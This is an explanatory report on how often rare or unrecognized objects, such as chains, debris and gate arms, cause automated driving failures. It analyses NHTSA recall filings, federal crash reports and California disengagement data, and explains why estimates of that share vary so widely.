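# How Often Rare or Unrecognized Objects Cause Automated Driving Failures

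## What it means to blame a failure on a rare object

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving, under set conditions, without a human watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. As is usual, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) apply the term ADS to Levels 3, 4 and 5 in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*. The best-known examples are robotaxis, cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Zoox, which Amazon owns, run them in US cities.

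When an automated car hits something or stops in the road, people often blame an object its software was never trained on, such as a fallen ladder or a chain across a lane. This explanation is plausible because engineers train detection software on recorded examples, and *LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation* (2020) reports that obstacles lying on the road are scarce in the datasets they use. But a car can also hit a rare object for reasons unrelated to the object's rarity. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the software works.

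### A chain across a driveway

In April 2025, a Waymo in Phoenix turned left into a parking lot and its front end touched a chain hanging across the entrance at a recorded speed of 5 mph. *Report 30270-11297* (2025) describes the incident and is one of the crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. A chain is a useful example because it can cause a driving system to fail at almost any stage.

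The system works out where it is by matching sensor readings against a stored map, a step called localization. If the chain was down when the mapping car came by, the map shows an open entrance.

Perception is the part that detects objects and estimates their type, position, motion and other properties. It uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. A chain is hard to detect because it has so little surface. *Fast, Accurate Thin-Structure Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2017) notes that thin objects such as wires, cables and branches are difficult for lidar, sonar and even pairs of cameras that judge depth. A lidar scan with few points can miss a small obstacle. If a few laser points land on the links, the software still has to work out whether they belong to something solid or to a strip of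 plastic tape.

Prediction estimates what other road users, and anything else that might move, will do next. The correct prediction for a chain is that it will barely move. The software could still get this wrong, for instance by mistaking the chain for a barrier that will lift as the car approaches.

Planning sets the car's path and speed. If perception reports the chain as a solid object across the path, the planner should stop the car. It may not, either because it gives too little priority to avoiding a light object or because it gives too much to clearing the street behind. Control then turns the plan into steering and braking. If the brakes engage too late, the car will hit the chain, just as it would if the lidar had missed it.

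Each stage works from the output of the stages before it. If the planner's input doesn't include the chain, the car will drive straight through it, and that is the correct choice given the input. A bystander couldn't tell these failures apart. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo's filing on collisions with chains and gates, doesn't separate them either. It attributes the collisions to how the company's system detected the object or how it responded.

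### Five kinds of failure

In a recall report, or Part 573 report, a manufacturer describes a safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA. These reports contain examples of five kinds of failure worth distinguishing, though few of the examples fit only one kind.

Sometimes the system doesn't detect a rare object, or detects it too late. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away. Zoox stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, and that it had found no similar event in its records. Smoke is more a hazard than an object, and the hard braking suggests that the car eventually registered something, so "not detected in time" would be a more exact label than "not detected".

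In other cases the system detects the rare object but misjudges what it is or how it behaves. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo hit the pickup from behind, and a second Waymo hit it several minutes later. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that the software may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's future motion. The software can only predict the motion of something it has detected, so both cars had presumably detected the pickup. The software seems to have misjudged how a vehicle moves when it is towed at an angle. An analyst could reasonably attribute the collisions to a rare object or to a prediction error.

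A system may also perceive a rare hazard correctly and handle it badly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. As an interim remedy, Waymo left the sensors unchanged and further restricted when and where its cars could drive, to make them less likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road.

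Automated driving systems also fail on ordinary objects. In May 2024 a Waymo vehicle pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed among the conditions for such a crash that the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm a contact would do. The car had detected the pole but misjudged it. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example of a system missing an object entirely. The researchers reviewed more than ten hours of road-test videos, comparing the street with the on-board screen that displays what the system perceives. In one scene a traffic-light pole is in plain view but does not appear on the screen.

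Last, the system may perceive every road user correctly but mispredict what one of them will do. In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. The situation to which Zoox traced the crash is ordinary: a car edges out of a driveway and stops while the robotaxi approaches at more than 40 mph. Zoox explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that the software could predict too confidently that the other car would continue into the lane, and plan the robotaxi's path accordingly.

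Of these events, only the smoke and the towed pickup are rare-object perception failures, meaning that the system contributed to them by not detecting a rare object or by misjudging its type or properties. Many failures fit none of the five kinds. In August 2026, Avride, another developer, recalled software that could move a car into the next lane without yielding properly to a vehicle already there. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company blamed inaccurate lateral maneuvers that its system made "with high confidence". This problem involved ordinary cars, so a list of rare objects would not have helped prevent it.

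### Rare is not the same as unrecognized

"Rare" describes how often an object appears in the world, while "unrecognized" describes how the system handled it. A car can recognize something rare, as happened with the flood, or misjudge something common, as happened with the pole. ISO 21448, the safety standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, has separate terms for the two. Fu and colleagues explain that a "triggering condition" is something outside the system, such as an unusual road user or glare, while an "output insufficiency" is an error in the system's own results, such as a missed object or a wrong trajectory.

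A rare object may go unrecognized for reasons other than its rarity. Lidar has trouble detecting a chain because the chain is thin, and it would have the same trouble if chains across driveways were common. More training examples might help little when the sensor returns no points from the object. A car also does not need to recognize an object to avoid it. A system that detects something solid, half a meter high, in its lane can brake for a ladder without identifying it as one.

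Some failures involve a familiar object in an unusual position. In May 2025 an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that at very low speeds its software might stop detecting a person lying right next to the vehicle, and filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A person is about the most familiar object in city traffic, though it is rare for one to be lying against the side of a car. Calling this a rare-object failure would stretch the term, because the fault Zoox described concerns the person's position and the car's low speed.

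An object's visibility to people also doesn't settle whether the software detected it. In a June 2024 letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA complained that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would avoid. The investigation covered incidents involving gates, chains and parked vehicles. Parked cars are more common than chains, but people can see both.

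### What a percentage needs

Estimating the share of failures that rare objects cause requires choosing which events to count, which denominator to use, and how to treat events with several causes. Each choice can change the estimate considerably.

The event might be a crash, any physical contact, or a disengagement, in which the system or the test driver ends automated driving during a test because of a failure or a safety concern. Khan and colleagues found that human drivers initiated 86 percent of the disengagements that companies reported in California for 2022 and 2023, some of them out of caution. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes that federal crash reports from before June 2025 also include contacts that are not true crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. The towed pickup case involved two collisions but one defect, so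 it has twice the weight in a count of crashes as in a count of recalls.

A cause's share of failures depends on the denominator, as the California reports show. Companies filed 6,562 disengagement reports for 2023, but many repeated the same wording, and Khan and colleagues found only 304 distinct descriptions. Prediction errors made up 11 percent of the distinct descriptions and 30 percent of the reports. Both figures are correct, but only the 30 percent reflects how often companies reported prediction errors, because the 11 percent counts each description once.

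Several causes in one event are the normal state of affairs. For the utility pole, Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold:

- the pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface;
- perception gave the pole a low damage score;
- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

Removing any one of these causes would have prevented this kind of crash. Waymo changed both the software and the map, so the crash could be classified as a perception failure or a mapping failure. Counting only the main cause requires choosing between them. Counting every contributing cause avoids the choice, but the shares then add up to more than 100 percent. Sometimes even the manufacturer leaves open whether the failure was in planning, perception, or both. After Waymo cars drove into freeway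 construction zones in 2026, the company attributed this to wrong priorities among hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

The answers can vary widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose companies report 100 crashes. In 85, another road user struck the automated car, and in the other 15, the automated car struck something. Five of those 15 involved rare objects, and the system had not detected the object in two of those five.

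| What counts as the failure (invented numbers) | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The car struck a rare object it had not detected | all 100 crashes | 2% |
| The car struck a rare object | all 100 crashes | 5% |
| The car struck a rare object it had not detected | the 15 crashes in which it struck something | 13% |
| The car struck a rare object | the 15 crashes in which it struck something | 33% |

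A writer can accurately report either "a third" or "2 percent", depending on how important they want rare objects to look. The rule for assigning crashes with several causes can also change these figures. If the car was also going too fast in one of the two crashes with undetected objects, a rule that counts only the main cause might assign that crash to planning, which would lower the 2 percent to 1 percent.

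Real crash records are less complete than this because they seldom show whether the system detected the object. Without that information, the share of all 100 crashes in which the car struck an undetected rare object could be anywhere from 0 to 5 percent. Some of the other 85 crashes may also involve a misjudged object. Suppose a car brakes hard for a drifting sheet of plastic that it mistakes for something solid, and the driver behind runs into it. The crash type is "rear-end", which describes the geometry of the crash but not its cause. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) describes how a team of analysts assigned such labels to 1,493 crashes from July 2021 through June 2025. This large dataset is useful for studying who hit whom, but the labels don't establish why the crashes happened.

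### The records that exist

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the question:

- California disengagement reports give the testing companies' own descriptions of why automated driving ended.
- Federal crash reports, which NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order, give the circumstances of each crash and what the car hit.
- Developers' safety analyses draw on the companies' own data about their fleets.
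- Recall filings and defect investigations sometimes give a cause, for a small and unrepresentative set of events.
- Crash investigations that use the vehicle's logs can trace a failure to a stage, one crash at a time.
- Records of robotaxis that stall or drive into emergency scenes cover failures that often involve no crash.
- Studies of human drivers' crashes provide a comparison, since people meet rare objects too.

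No public dataset has a field for recording a rare object as the cause of a failure. California gives companies a blank space to describe the facts behind a disengagement, with no set categories, and their entries range from a phrase to several sentences. A federal crash report that NHTSA (2025) received from Waymo has entries for the car's movement, the type of roadway, the weather and the thing it hit, which in that case was "Other Fixed Object", a label that could mean a chain or a lamp post. The recall form does have a space for the cause of a defect, and Zoox used it to explain its Las Vegas crash, but the entry in the chain and gate recall is "NR", for "not reported". Almost a year earlier, in a June 2024 letter, NHTSA had asked Waymo for the causal and contributing factors of each incident.

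## California disengagement reports: the causes that testing companies state

From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies that tested automated cars on its public roads to report each disengagement and its cause to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). These reports are an obvious place to look for rare objects, because the form had a space where a company could name an object, such as a ladder in the road, that led to a disengagement.

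### What companies had to file

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to report automation failures and takeovers made for safety in cars with a test driver. For cars with no driver, they had to report any time safety required switching the automation off. They filed once a year, for the twelve months ending on November 30.

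The DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), has one row per event. The company entered the date, the vehicle, the type of road, whether a driver was present, and who or what ended the automated driving. The last column is a blank space for the "facts causing disengagement". Under the rule, companies were to describe these in plain language that a non-technical person could follow, and to include facts about weather, road surface, traffic, construction, emergencies and collisions, all of which are outside the car. The form has no column for the object involved or for whether the system had detected it.

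The latest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) gives the total distance driven by test cars as over 9 million miles. That is about twice the 4,498,066 miles that the Escalon Times gave for the year before in *Test miles logged by autonomous vehicle permit holders*. The DMV's announcement doesn't give a total for disengagements. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, gives counts from the DMV's data for three companies: 244 for Nuro, 174 for Waymo and 20 for Zoox. Consumer Watchdog used the numbers to argue that Nuro isn't ready. The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

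Companies had to report disengagements during testing, but not during commercial rides offered to the public under a deployment permit. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together logged roughly 23 million test miles over about the same period, so the reporting requirement did not cover most of Waymo's driving.

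### The Department of Transportation's count

Khan and colleagues produced the most detailed public breakdown of these reports in a study for the US Department of Transportation. It covers all 8,216 reports for 2022 and all 6,562 for 2023. The researchers read each distinct description, assigned it to one of 38 detailed causes in seven categories, and counted how many reports used it. They excluded reports with an unknown cause and those in which a driver had switched the system off by mistake, which left 14,617 reports.

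| Category | 2022 reports | 2023 reports | Share of both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1,534 | 1,980 | 24% |
| Planning | 2,345 | 546 | 21% |
| System (hardware and software faults) | 954 | 1,580 | 17% |
| Perception | 1,694 | 832 | 17% |
| Control | 588 | 1,096 | 11% |
| Localization | 894 | 372 | 9% |
| Factors outside the automated system | 142 | 60 | 1% |

Khan and colleagues published these shares. Adding up their yearly counts gives slightly different figures for planning (20 percent) and control (12 percent), but the differences are not important.

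The detailed cause that companies reported most often was a wrong estimate of what another road user would do, at 24 percent. "Inaccurate object detection" came second at 12 percent, followed by motion planning and hardware problems at 9 percent each, and failure to yield at 8 percent.

Unusual objects and road conditions appear by name only in the bottom row of the table. For 2022, that row contains 72 reports of other road users behaving poorly, 22 of construction zones, 21 of an obstacle in the path, 17 of unexpected road conditions, and 10 of another vehicle making an illegal maneuver. For 2023, it contains 60 reports, of which 27 are of other road users behaving poorly and between 12 and 32 are of construction zones, obstacles or unexpected road conditions.

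### A floor and a ceiling

Khan and colleagues' numbers allow a rough lower and upper limit on the disengagements caused by rare objects, although they did not set out to count these. The lower limit includes only the reports in which a company named an obstacle, a construction zone or an unexpected road condition. The upper limit is what the count would be if every case of inaccurate object detection had involved a rare object.

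| | 2022 | 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with a known cause | 8,151 | 6,466 | 14,617 |
| Floor: unusual object or road condition named | 60 (0.7%) | 12–32 (0.2–0.5%) | 72–92 (0.5–0.6%) |
| Ceiling: all inaccurate object detection | 1,351 (16.6%) | 333 (5.2%) | 1,684 (11.5%) |

The lower bound includes disengagements that may not have been caused by a failure to perceive a rare object. A company that wrote "obstacle in path" did not state that its software had missed the obstacle. The car may have detected a heap of gravel but found no way around it. Construction zones are also not especially rare in a city. If the lower bound included only proven rare-object perception failures, it would be zero.

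The 11.5 percent ceiling may also leave out some misjudged rare objects, because it covers only what companies labeled as object detection. When two Waymo cars hit the towed pickup in Phoenix, the company said they had incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion. A test driver who had intervened in time might well have described the problem the same way, and the case would then be counted among the 3,514 prediction reports instead of under object detection. Adding the reports from the floor, which are in a separate category, raises the ceiling only to about 12 percent.

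The reports don't show where between these limits the true share lies, because "object" could mean a ladder, a bus or a pedestrian. The study has a separate label for inaccurate car detection, with only 22 reports in 2022. Some of the other 1,351 may also involve cars, because the labels probably follow the testers' wording. A report that used the word "object" would then go under objects even if the object was a car.

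The label could also cover several different errors. Fu and colleagues distinguish missed objects, "ghost" objects that aren't there, objects detected with the wrong position or size, and objects put in the wrong class. A car that brakes for a ghost object has a detection problem, but there is no rare object in front of it. Khan and colleagues recommend that future data at least separate errors about static obstacles from errors about moving ones, which the current reports don't do consistently.

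General knowledge about driving isn't enough to estimate the share of detection errors that involve rare objects, either. Ordinary objects vastly outnumber rare ones, which suggests that most errors involve ordinary objects. But detection software should be much worse at rare objects, which would raise their share. As an invented example, suppose a car passes 10,000 ordinary objects for every rare one and misses one ordinary object in 100,000. If it also misses one rare object in 10, half of all its misses are rare objects. If it misses one rare object in 100, the share drops to 9 percent. The disengagement reports contain neither the number of objects passed nor the miss rates, so it would be a mistake to use the midpoint of 6 percent as a best guess.

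### How much of this is Apple

Apple filed 5,982 of the 8,216 disengagement reports for 2022 (73 percent) and 3,194 of the 6,562 for 2023 (49 percent). Any average over all the reports therefore depends heavily on one company that never ran a robotaxi service.

Prediction was the leading cause of disengagements in California because of Apple's reports. Khan and colleagues assigned 25 percent of Apple's 2022 reports and 60 percent of its 2023 reports to prediction, which is about 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction reports from all companies. Without Apple, the share of reports assigned to prediction falls from 24 percent to roughly 2 percent.

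The 2023 perception reports have a similar problem on a smaller scale. About 600 of the 832 came from another developer, aiMotive, which filed 708 reports that year, 85 percent of them about perception.

The robotaxi operators Waymo and Zoox filed only 400 of the 14,778 reports, so the combined data reflect little of their experience. Perception accounted for 45 percent of Waymo's reports in 2022 and 25 percent in 2023, or about a third over the two years, which is twice the share in the combined data. The perception category also includes lane markings and traffic lights, so objects, and rare objects in particular, may account for less than a third. Even so, Waymo's higher perception share means that the 11.5 percent ceiling may not hold for its fleet.

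### The same company, a year later

Some of the causes that companies state changed a lot in frequency from one year to the next. Unless there was a good reason for the changes, this suggests that the stated causes don't measure something stable about a company's software. Planning fell from 32 percent of Apple's reports to under 8 percent, while prediction's share more than doubled. Localization made up 30 percent of aiMotive's reports in 2022 and none in 2023. Control fell only from 54 to 51 percent of Waymo's reports.

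The combined data suggest that test drivers began to describe similar failures differently, though Apple may have fixed its planner. "Failure to yield", which belongs to planning, dropped from 12 percent of all reports to 1 percent, while wrong estimates of other road users' behavior rose from 19 to 31 percent. If a test car starts to pull out in front of a cyclist and the driver brakes, the driver can correctly write either that the car failed to yield or that it misjudged where the cyclist was going. Khan and colleagues found that test drivers wrote their descriptions from prompts that their companies supplied, and that companies changed these prompts between the two years. This could shift hundreds of reports from one category to another without any change in the cars.

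The drop in inaccurate object detection, from 17 percent to 5, is also suspect because some companies joined the program in 2023, others left, and the mix of roads changed. About 60 percent of disengagements took place on streets in 2022, compared with 24 percent in 2023. Freeways have fewer chains and utility poles near the car's path than alleys do, and the debris is different.

Repeated wording adds to the problem, since each of the 542 distinct descriptions from the two years was used in 27 reports on average. Counting each description once doesn't solve this, because it gives the most weight to whichever company varies its wording most. Bosch, a newcomer in 2023, supplied 137 of that year's 304 distinct descriptions, most of them about control. As a result, control rose from 11 to 28 percent of distinct descriptions and became the leading cause by that measure.

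Khan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Pro examples from 2022 and had it classify the 2023 reports. It agreed with the human reviewers on 95 percent of the reports, but on only 74 to 78 percent of the distinct descriptions. Stock phrases are easier to classify than the unusual wordings, where one would hope to find the unusual objects.

### Drivers who don't wait to find out

A test driver's job is to take over before anything goes wrong, and Khan and colleagues note that companies told their drivers to disengage whenever they had any doubt. This is good practice, but it makes the cause of a disengagement harder to establish. If a driver sees a mattress in the lane and takes the wheel, the software may have missed the mattress, or it may have detected it and been about to brake. The driver can't tell which, and taking over removes the best evidence, which is what the car would have done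 next.

Waymo simulates what would have happened without a disengagement, and Khan and colleagues report that it disregards the cases in which nothing bad would have followed. The remaining cases are presumably more serious. If another company reports every precautionary takeover, its list will contain different kinds of event from Waymo's. For example, if a test driver takes over because of a mattress that the software would have avoided, the other company would report the disengagement and Waymo would not.

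The Robot Report also says of the 2023 figures that each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things, and Apple's numbers already stood out then. The California DMV has also described the reporting duty inconsistently. The old rule limited it to failures and safety concerns, but the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules says that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine ones.

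Occasionally a disengagement leads directly to a crash, and the cause becomes much clearer. In October 2021 a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a center divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly's background paper, NHTSA found that the software had mistaken a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location, and that the automated system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the impact. The divider and sign were ordinary objects, and a failure to recognize them did not cause the crash, though someone who knew only what the car had struck could easily have guessed that it did.

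### What earlier analyses found

Researchers have sorted California's reports by cause for most of the time the state has collected them, using different categories each time. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) attributed most disengagements to the machine learning used for perception and for deciding and controlling what the car does. Fu and colleagues object that this work does not clearly separate faults, where something breaks, from insufficiencies, where the system works as built but isn't good enough. Failing to detect a ladder would normally be an insufficiency.

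*Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) covers the reports from September 2014 to November 2018, when cars disengaged 159,840 times over 3.7 million miles. The researchers excluded about 147,000 reports from two companies because these companies gave "operator takeover" as the explanation for every disengagement that a human had initiated. They also excluded planned tests, disengagements in parking facilities and reports without a usable cause. This left 5,731 reports, less than 4 percent of the original number.

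According to Khan and colleagues' summary, planning accounted for 35 percent of these, hardware and software for 26, perception for 21, the environment and other road users for 12, and control for 7. The environment category includes an item called "road debris or rough surface", along with weather, faded lane markings, emergency vehicles, blocked lanes, construction and the behavior of other drivers. Any disengagements that companies attributed to debris are part of that 12 percent, but the summary gives no separate figure for them.

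Waymo's list for 2016 is small but more specific. The company attributed 2 of 124 disengagements, or 1.6 percent, to debris. That share is close to the lower bound from the later data, and it has the same uncertainty, since the perception category might include other disengagements caused by rare or unrecognized objects.

Fu and colleagues classified over 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports. They attributed 69 percent to insufficiencies and 14 percent to faults, and found the rest unclear or outside the scope of their study. About half of the insufficiencies concerned the system's model of the world around the car, and another 43 percent concerned its planned motion. The world-model category covers more than objects that the system missed or misclassified. It also includes problems with the map, the car's own position and the predicted paths of other road users, so it would count a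 case in which the system detected a cyclist but did not predict the cyclist's left turn.

The share of disengagements attributed to perception looks fairly steady across the studies that report one, at 21 percent for 2014 to 2018 and 17 percent for 2022 and 2023. This could easily be a coincidence, because the mix of companies changed so much and the earlier study had to discard so many reports.

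### The case for using the reports anyway

Claims Journal (2020) called the mileage and disengagement figures a selective snapshot, but also the only standardized measure of the technology available to the US public. Federal crash reporting has since added another, but crashes are a narrow sample of what goes wrong because test drivers usually prevent them. A system that regularly misses objects could cause many disengagements before it hits anything, and California's scheme was able to record those near misses.

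The reports also cover companies that disclose little else. In 2023, 18 companies filed reports, including some that have never carried a passenger. A study of robotaxi crashes would omit most of these companies.

A company that has to explain thousands of disengagements to a regulator would presumably rather blame something strange in the road than its own software. Companies also had an opening to do so, because the rule called for information about construction and road surface. If rare objects caused a large share of the disengagements, companies should have mentioned them often, but they named an unusual object or road condition in well under 1 percent of reports. This is decent evidence that companies did not generally blame rare objects. The evidence is weaker because so many of the descriptions were stock phrases, and a driver choosing from a short list can report an unusual object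 only if the list has a suitable entry.

Companies attributed 83 percent of the disengagements in these two years to something other than perception, which makes it hard to argue that most came from undetected rare objects. Relabeling could account for part of that figure, but hardly for the hardware faults, lane-keeping problems and map errors. The reports don't distinguish a system that misses one ladder a year from one that misses one bus a year.

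### What replaced the reports

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that end disengagement reporting, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It explained that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters had also asked for the change, partly to avoid the work of reporting routine deactivations.

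Companies must now report system failures instead, meaning malfunctions that keep the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. For test cars, this covers cases in which the driver took over because of such a failure. The California DMV's new rule closes one loophole by requiring companies to report these failures whatever a simulation predicts about the outcome. It also sets categories for the cause, including software, hardware, other road users, weather, road surface or traffic, and construction, but there is still no category for perception. A company would probably report a missed ladder under "type of software issue", if it reports it at all. Software that has never learned to detect ladders has not obviously malfunctioned, although the definition also covers degraded performance.

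A separate report on hard braking is more promising. Companies with testing permits must report when the automated system brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows the car by 3 meters per second or more. For each event, they must state what type of object the system perceived. The examples in the rule are another vehicle, a vulnerable road user, an object on the road, a roadside object, and "no recognized object". The old form had no such field. If companies fill it in carefully, researchers can count how often test cars braked hard for objects on the road other than vehicles or people, and how often they braked hard for something they could not identify.

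The reporting rule for braking events applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher, so a chain across a parking-lot entrance would usually not qualify. The car also has to brake, so when the system never detects an object, there is no braking event to report. Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, under the DMV's memo *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

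## Federal crash reports: what automated vehicles hit

Unlike California's disengagement form, the federal crash report has an entry for what the car hit. The public files include this entry and the company's own narrative of the crash, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the NHTSA web page that hosts the data.

Two NHTSA employees presented counts from these reports in early 2026. Wiacek covered the crash types in January. In February, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) added a chart of what the cars ran into. Both presentations used the same 1,493 crashes, which run through June 2025, so neither is an independent check on the other.

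### How the analysts sorted the crashes

NHTSA's analysts read the narrative of each crash, checked entries such as the damaged area of the car, and chose a crash type. They also noted whether a safety driver was present and whether the system was still driving at impact. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a safety driver may have taken over before the impact.

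*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study of the same federal reports, uses the crash-type codes from NHTSA's national databases of human drivers' crashes. This makes automated vehicles' crashes easier to compare with those of human drivers.

Light vehicles, mostly cars and vans, account for 1,437 of the crashes. Heavy vehicles, shuttles and a few Level 3 prototypes account for the other 56.

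| Crash type | Share of 1,437 light-vehicle crashes |
|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31% |
| Sideswipe or angle, same direction | 21% |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 20% |
| Forward impact, single driver | 10% |
| Sideswipe or angle, opposite direction | 6% |
| Straight crossing paths | 4% |
| Turn across another vehicle's path | 3% |
| Turn into another vehicle's path | 2% |
| Head-on | 1% |
| Driving off the road, right or left | 2% |

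In the three largest groups of crashes, another vehicle usually hit the automated one. Wiacek found that the automated vehicle was hit in 97 percent of rear-end crashes and 94 percent of same-direction sideswipes. Espeland reports that it was hit in 95 percent of the 201 crashes in which one vehicle backed into another. The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60 percent of all crashes with the system engaged. In some of these, it had pulled over for a passenger, who opened a door into a passing car.

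These figures show that in most crashes the car didn't hit a rare object, but a perception error could still have contributed, because a car can make a mistake and then get hit. In August 2025, a shuttle from the developer May Mobility stopped for a pedestrian who wasn't there, and the vehicle behind ran into it one second later, according to the company's report to NHTSA. The analysts' method would classify this as a rear-end crash in which the automated vehicle was struck while stopped. So the 78 percent of rear-ended driverless cars that had already stopped may include some that stopped for no good reason.

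### What the cars drove into

In 144 crashes, the automated vehicle moved forward into a stationary object, an animal, a pedestrian or a parked vehicle. There was no safety driver in 106 of these. In another 21, a safety driver was present but the system was still driving at impact.

Espeland reports the breakdown of these 127 crashes in percentages, and only one set of whole-number counts fits both the percentages and the totals. Assigning those counts to objects requires assuming that the bars in the chart follow the order of its legend. The resulting counts for animals, pedestrians and parked vehicles agree with a separate table in the presentation, which supports this assumption.

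| What the vehicle hit | No safety driver | Safety driver, system engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Debris | 18 (17%) | 7 (33%) |
| Speed bumps and other undercarriage contacts | 14 (13%) | 4 (19%) |
| Chains, cables and ropes | 13 (12%) | 2 (10%) |
| Automatic gate arms | 11 (10%) | 0 |
| Other stationary objects and miscellaneous | 32 (30%) | 1 (5%) |
| Animals | 10 (9%) | 3 (14%) |
| Pedestrians | 5 (5%) | 1 (5%) |
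| Parked vehicles | 3 (3%) | 3 (14%) |
| Total | 106 | 21 |

The driverless cars hit chains, cables and ropes 13 times but drove forward into parked vehicles only 3 times. A robotaxi passes far more parked vehicles than chains, so it must be much more likely to hit any given chain than any given parked vehicle. This difference is the best support in the federal data for the idea that unusual objects are hard for these systems. The comparison is rough because some crashes counted as sideswipes may have been scrapes with parked cars.

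"Debris" covers very different situations. In June 2024, a Waymo in Chandler, Arizona, hit what the company described to NHTSA as a "small round object" in its lane, at a recorded speed of 44 mph. Another Waymo drove into cardboard in San Francisco at 12 mph, according to a February 2023 report to NHTSA. In other crashes, the debris had only just entered the vehicle's path. In Los Angeles, a panel fell off a recreational vehicle in front of a Waymo, which hit the panel, the company told NHTSA. In Austin, a Waymo hit a piece of debris that was moving across the road after the vehicle ahead struck it, according to the company's June 2025 report to NHTSA. Even perfect object recognition might not have prevented these last two collisions.

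The chains, cables and ropes in these reports come closest to what people imagine as an object the software has never seen. Waymo told NHTSA that in April 2025 one of its vehicles in San Francisco drove into a cord hanging across the road, attached to a plastic chair in the opposing lane. Training sets probably contain few examples like this.

Chains, however, recur often enough that developers know about them. Waymo told NHTSA that by late December 2024 its whole fleet had new software that made collisions with chains and gates much less likely. In May 2025, a Waymo in Tempe still hit a hanging chain while turning into a parking lot, according to a report to NHTSA. Electrek (2026) describes two Tesla robotaxis that also drove into chains at parking-lot entrances, one in Austin in September 2025 and one in Dallas in May 2026.

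Undercarriage contacts involve much more familiar objects, such as speed bumps. A car that scrapes a speed bump may have identified it correctly but driven over it too fast. In June 2025, Waymo reported to NHTSA that the underside of one of its cars had touched a raised gate track as the car drove through the gate at 10 mph.

Gate arms are also a normal part of parking lots, but their timing can cause problems. In December 2024, a Waymo in Los Angeles stopped at a closed arm and waited while it rose for another vehicle. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the car then tried to go through, and the arm came down on its front. The car had evidently detected the arm, since it stopped for it. Its error, if it made one, was in predicting how long the arm would stay up or in deciding to follow.

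The presentations don't list the 32 remaining objects, but individual reports suggest that at least some are ordinary. In June 2024, a Waymo leaving a driveway in San Francisco hit a gate reader box at 2 mph, the company told NHTSA. Similar crashes happened after the period the analysts studied. An Avride car in Dallas hit a stationary dumpster at 17 mph, according to the company's December 2025 report to NHTSA, and Electrek lists a metal fence, a curb and a wooden electrical pole among the objects Tesla's robotaxis have hit in Austin.

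### Working out a share

Debris, undercarriage contacts, chains and gate arms account for 56 of the 106 driverless forward impacts, or 53 percent. These 56 crashes are 5.4 percent of all 1,033 driverless light-vehicle crashes.

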